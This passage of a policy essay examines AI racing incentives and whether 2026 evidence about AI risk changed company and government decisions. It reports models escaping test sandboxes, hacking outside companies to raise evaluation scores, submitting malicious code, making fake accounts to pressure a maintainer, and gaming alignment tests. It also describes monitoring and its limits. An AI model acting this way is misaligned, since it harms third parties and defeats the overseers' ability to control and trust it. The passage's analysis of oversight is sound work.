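A mistaken belief about a rival helped start or speed up both programmes, and correcting it did not stop either one. By then each had budgets, factories and staff, and people had found other reasons to continue. This supports the view that incentives matter more than ignorance, at least once a race is under way. It also counts against Finnveden's hope that correcting unforced errors would remove most AI risk. A company that has borrowed billions to build data centres may keep racing even after it learns that its rival is a year behind.

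Two cases can't settle the question, especially since historians pay more attention to programmes that continued than to ones that governments quietly cancelled.

The threshold experiments also show that the two explanations are hard to separate. The students had about the same money at stake whether or not they knew the threshold. Knowing it changed what was in each student's interest, and most of those who knew it cooperated. Information may therefore do most to prevent a race when it changes what is in each competitor's interest. Telling a laboratory head that AI becomes dangerous "at some point" barely changes the incentive to take one more step.

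### Publishing AI forecasts and test results

Published AI forecasts and test results could slow developers down or spur them on, and the case of Sputnik, the first satellite, suggests the latter. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) concludes that falling behind in such a race makes AI development less safe. A benchmark that moves a company from first place to third could have the same effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too, so an announcement meant to discourage competitors may spur them on instead.

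Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon could also make the race seem more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can lead states to take needless risks. Their example is now dated, because they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. If progress really is fast, correcting the hype won't remove the pressure to take risks.

Secrecy has risks too, because it leaves competitors to imagine the worst, as Americans did about Soviet missiles. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a competitor with little capability leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, so evidence of a wide gap in capability may slow a race. Published results also reach people outside the race, including regulators and the developers who called for a slowdown in 2026.

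Little direct evidence shows which effect is larger, because companies also respond to investors, customers and the supply of chips. Still, the models suggest that a detailed ranking of close competitors is the riskiest kind of result to publish. Evidence that a certain type of training makes systems deceptive is safer, since every developer can learn of the danger without gaining an advantage over the others. A company could give exact capability scores to a regulator and tell the public only which danger thresholds its AI system had crossed.

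### Turning knowledge into restraint

Information about rivals is much more useful when there is an agreement to enforce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to limit their pace, with each developing systems internally before releasing them. The longer a company's internal progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat.

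Suppose two companies each earn 10 units a month for two years if both keep to the agreed pace, or 240 in total. A company that cheats earns 30 a month until its rival notices, after which they race and each earns 4 a month. If the rival notices after three months, the cheater earns 174 in total and would have done better by complying. If the rival takes eight months, the cheater earns 304. With these figures, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than about five and a half months. Outside inspectors who report on internal models could keep the time to detection below that, even if neither company became more trustworthy.

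Knowing the size of a lead can also help rivals reach a deal. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Many countries accepted this kind of bargain when they gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear power. But when the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of lead, so both sides need a fairly accurate estimate of it.

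A joint assessment of the danger could do for AI what the international panel on ozone did for CFCs, and AI advisers that gave every government the same conclusion might help. However, governments can treat such an assessment as part of the negotiation. *The global politics of scientific consensus* argues that states dispute the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to strengthen their bargaining positions. A country behind in AI would gain from a report concluding that the leading country should stop, and the leading country would have a reason to reject it.

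Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend changing the incentives directly when scientists can't find the threshold. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a country that refused to join lost more than it gained by continuing to make CFCs. An AI agreement could deny advanced chips to companies and countries that refused inspection. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on missiles, because a satellite photograph of a data centre can't show which model a company is training inside.

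## Whether evidence about AI risk has changed decisions about AI

Between June and November 2026, AI companies and governments made several decisions soon after new evidence of AI's dangers came out. Commercial and political pressure was building at the same time, so the order of events can't show what caused each decision. Causes are easiest to trace for the decisions companies made about their own tests.

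### Incidents during safety tests

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

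Every step of the causal chain is visible in this case. The information existed, it reached people who believed it, and they could fix the problem without asking anyone else. The suspension probably caused little disruption, since no product had to wait for it. The suspension was also incomplete, because some of the actions had happened outside evaluations.

Anthropic had already received several warnings. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the simulation was misconfigured and was online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and that the search missed some. In August, while collecting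 transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, staff found the missing ones and a fourth incident, from January. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and was discovered because an outsider was going to read the files. Outside evaluation can therefore produce information before the evaluator has read anything.

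Anthropic also built software that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company's response grew as the incidents accumulated, which makes it more likely that incidents drove its decisions. But the suspension can't be attributed to the October discovery alone, because Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to look careful.

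The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped providing internet access as standard in its cyber tests after an incident with Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

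OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

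Altman's statements are unusually direct evidence because he made the decision and described both his change of mind and his reason for acting. But a company that has just broken into two others also has legal and reputational reasons to stop. To separate these causes, an investigator could look at developers that had no incident of their own. If those developers read about the break-ins and changed nothing, the information alone was probably not enough to change decisions.

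People can also draw different lessons from the same incident. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin points out that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming its incidents on the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Calvin's criticisms and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the letter better.

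A wrong setting can't explain the AISI runs, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The diagnosis matters because a dishonest model may need retraining, which takes much longer than correcting a setting.

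### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is a documented change in belief, but it had no obvious effect on what the company built or released.

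METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

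These judgements are compatible because they rest on different parts of Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

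A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a weak test adds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the company's tests give a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result lowers the chance of danger only to 8.6%. If the next model is more capable and the initial chance is 40%, the same result lowers it only to 36%. A reviewer could reasonably be relaxed about the first model and alarmed about the second, even though both passed the same tests.

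The tests may be weak because models can recognise them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to game it during training.

METR has had some influence on what Anthropic writes. It concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the company's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In May, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, it reviewed the August report's section on the same risk. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly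 crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

A threshold can restrain a company only if crossing it has consequences. Calvin says the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. The August report also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among recent policy changes. Outside reviewers can show that an argument is weak, but the company still decides what to do about it.

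### The withdrawal of two models in June

The US government took the strongest action of the year. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

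The action was binding, but it is hard to connect to particular evidence. Officials may have seen a worrying test result. They may also have been thinking about China, since export controls exist largely to keep technology from foreign rivals. Politics is another possible cause, because Anthropic clashed with the Department of War during the year. It is also unclear what changed in the 19 days before the models returned. Anthropic might have fixed a fault, or the government might have decided its first judgement was wrong.

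The government has made these questions harder to answer by withholding information about the framework, which it was still refusing to release in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Other developers therefore can't learn which results would lead the government to stop a release, and Congress can't judge whether the tests are any good.

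### What companies keep secret

Companies withhold evidence too. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more access than for its October review, which was based only on the company's risk report, and it learned more. But the study states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could therefore show readers less of its reasoning than in the October review, which had no redactions.

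Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The race models partly support this reason, because details of how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them, so readers knew evidence was missing.

Full publication might not have resolved much. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Cotra thinks this uncertainty is a reason for more openness. Nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so auditors have no standard to check a company against, and researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would help only if the regulator had the expertise to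 understand the evidence.

### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By early August it had 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

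The letter's signatories were mainly concerned about intense competition at a time when AI was starting to automate its own development, which is more an argument about the future than a response to one finding. OpenAI had disclosed the break-ins a week before the letter appeared, and this may have persuaded some people to sign. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause or slowdown on 4 June. The break-ins can't have caused Anthropic's view, though they may have made it easier for people elsewhere to express it.

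The government's most visible response came two months later, on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism, which is quite different from what the employees had requested.

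Public opinion is another possible cause of the accord. In a poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll came out after the accord, but companies could have noticed this concern earlier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A voluntary accord can reassure voters without making AI safer, so public worry doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

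### Amodei's proposals

Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower AI development and another in November proposing a plan for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI is surpassing people in one field after another and that developers must slow down enough to handle the most dangerous period safely. He rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

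The plan has five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power over the overall pace of AI development. Under the limit on self-improvement, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

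According to Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*), Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably in September, but the November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write the rules to suit itself (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). There are grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

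The objection concerns Amodei's motives and doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger. It is also stronger against the plan's compulsory audits, which would burden small competitors most, than against its waiting period, which would first restrain whichever company had the strongest model. Still, a politician who distrusts Amodei may ignore a correct warning from him. Independent evaluators could help if they can publish enough of their evidence.

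Amodei defends Anthropic by citing decisions that cost it money, such as adopting strict biological safeguards and delaying Mythos. He also says the company played a key role in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version. Calvin lists decisions that suggest the opposite, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replies that this was ordinary business and began before he called for a slower pace. Someone can sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still think that one company slowing down would achieve little if others don't.

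No federal law had followed by early December. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may improve the plan's chances for reasons unrelated to the evidence about AI.

### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei's September plan also called for coordination with China. That month, during a state visit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Such visits take months to prepare, so his essay is unlikely to have been the main cause.

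Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

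Without a written text, neither government can accuse the other of breaking a promise, and neither has made a concession it might regret. The incident channel is more concrete. A government could use it to warn the other quickly in a crisis, but it would have to be willing to admit that something had gone wrong.

### Employees who doubt their own models

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

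AI developers are a useful test of whether belief in AI risk leads to action, because they know the models well. So far, that belief has led to conditional statements. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic judged in its August report that a misaligned model was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. If the company kept a dangerous model off the market but still used it for research, most of that risk would therefore remain, and the public would have less information about what the model can do.

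Axios doesn't say what share of employees hold these doubts, and most of them can't stop a release. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that depends on what he and other senior people believe. METR's judgement is no reassurance about these newer models either, because it relied on the limited capabilities of the July models, and Axios describes the internal ones as far more powerful than those on sale.

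### Which kinds of information moved decisions

| Decision in 2026 | Information available | Recorded change in belief | Other possible causes | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Unclear | Unclear | Rivalry with China, politics | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training | Break-ins by its own agents | Altman says developers may have to slow down | Legal and public pressure | No |
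| Anthropic raises its misalignment rating | Tests and incidents | From "very low" to "low" | Outside criticism of its reports | No |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | Incidents, the letter, Amodei's first essay | None clearly documented | Public opinion, a wish to avoid stricter rules | No |
| Anthropic ends live web access in internal evaluations | Actions on real websites | The actions showed a need for tighter limits | Earlier incidents, the coming share sale | Only inside the company |
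| US and China discuss guardrails | Unclear | Both endorse human control in public | Wider diplomacy | No |

The evidence is strongest that incidents changed decisions. The responses came soon after the incidents and fitted the problems, and more than one organisation reacted in a similar way. Tests and reviews changed ratings and the wording of reports. Arguments attracted signatures and put slower AI development on the political agenda. No decision in the table can be traced to a formal forecast, and the expert panel's median date of 2050 for its broad milestone is unlikely to have made anyone act sooner.

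But this ranking may have more to do with how much sacrifice each response required than with persuasiveness. A company could respond to the incidents by making small changes by itself, while acting on the letter and the essays required rivals and governments to accept large losses together. Companies might also have accepted an argument for turning off internet access during tests, and they might have changed nothing after an incident that required a year's delay. OpenAI's pause is the best evidence that an incident can lead a company to make a larger sacrifice. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training after the incidents.

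The public record probably makes companies look more responsive to evidence than they are. They have good reason to announce a problem together with its solution, and much less reason to disclose a warning they ignored. Their decisions would be easier to judge if they set release thresholds in advance, as Anthropic's earlier safety policy partly did. Amodei defends the later, looser version as necessary flexibility, but under it outsiders cannot predict what evidence would make the company stop.
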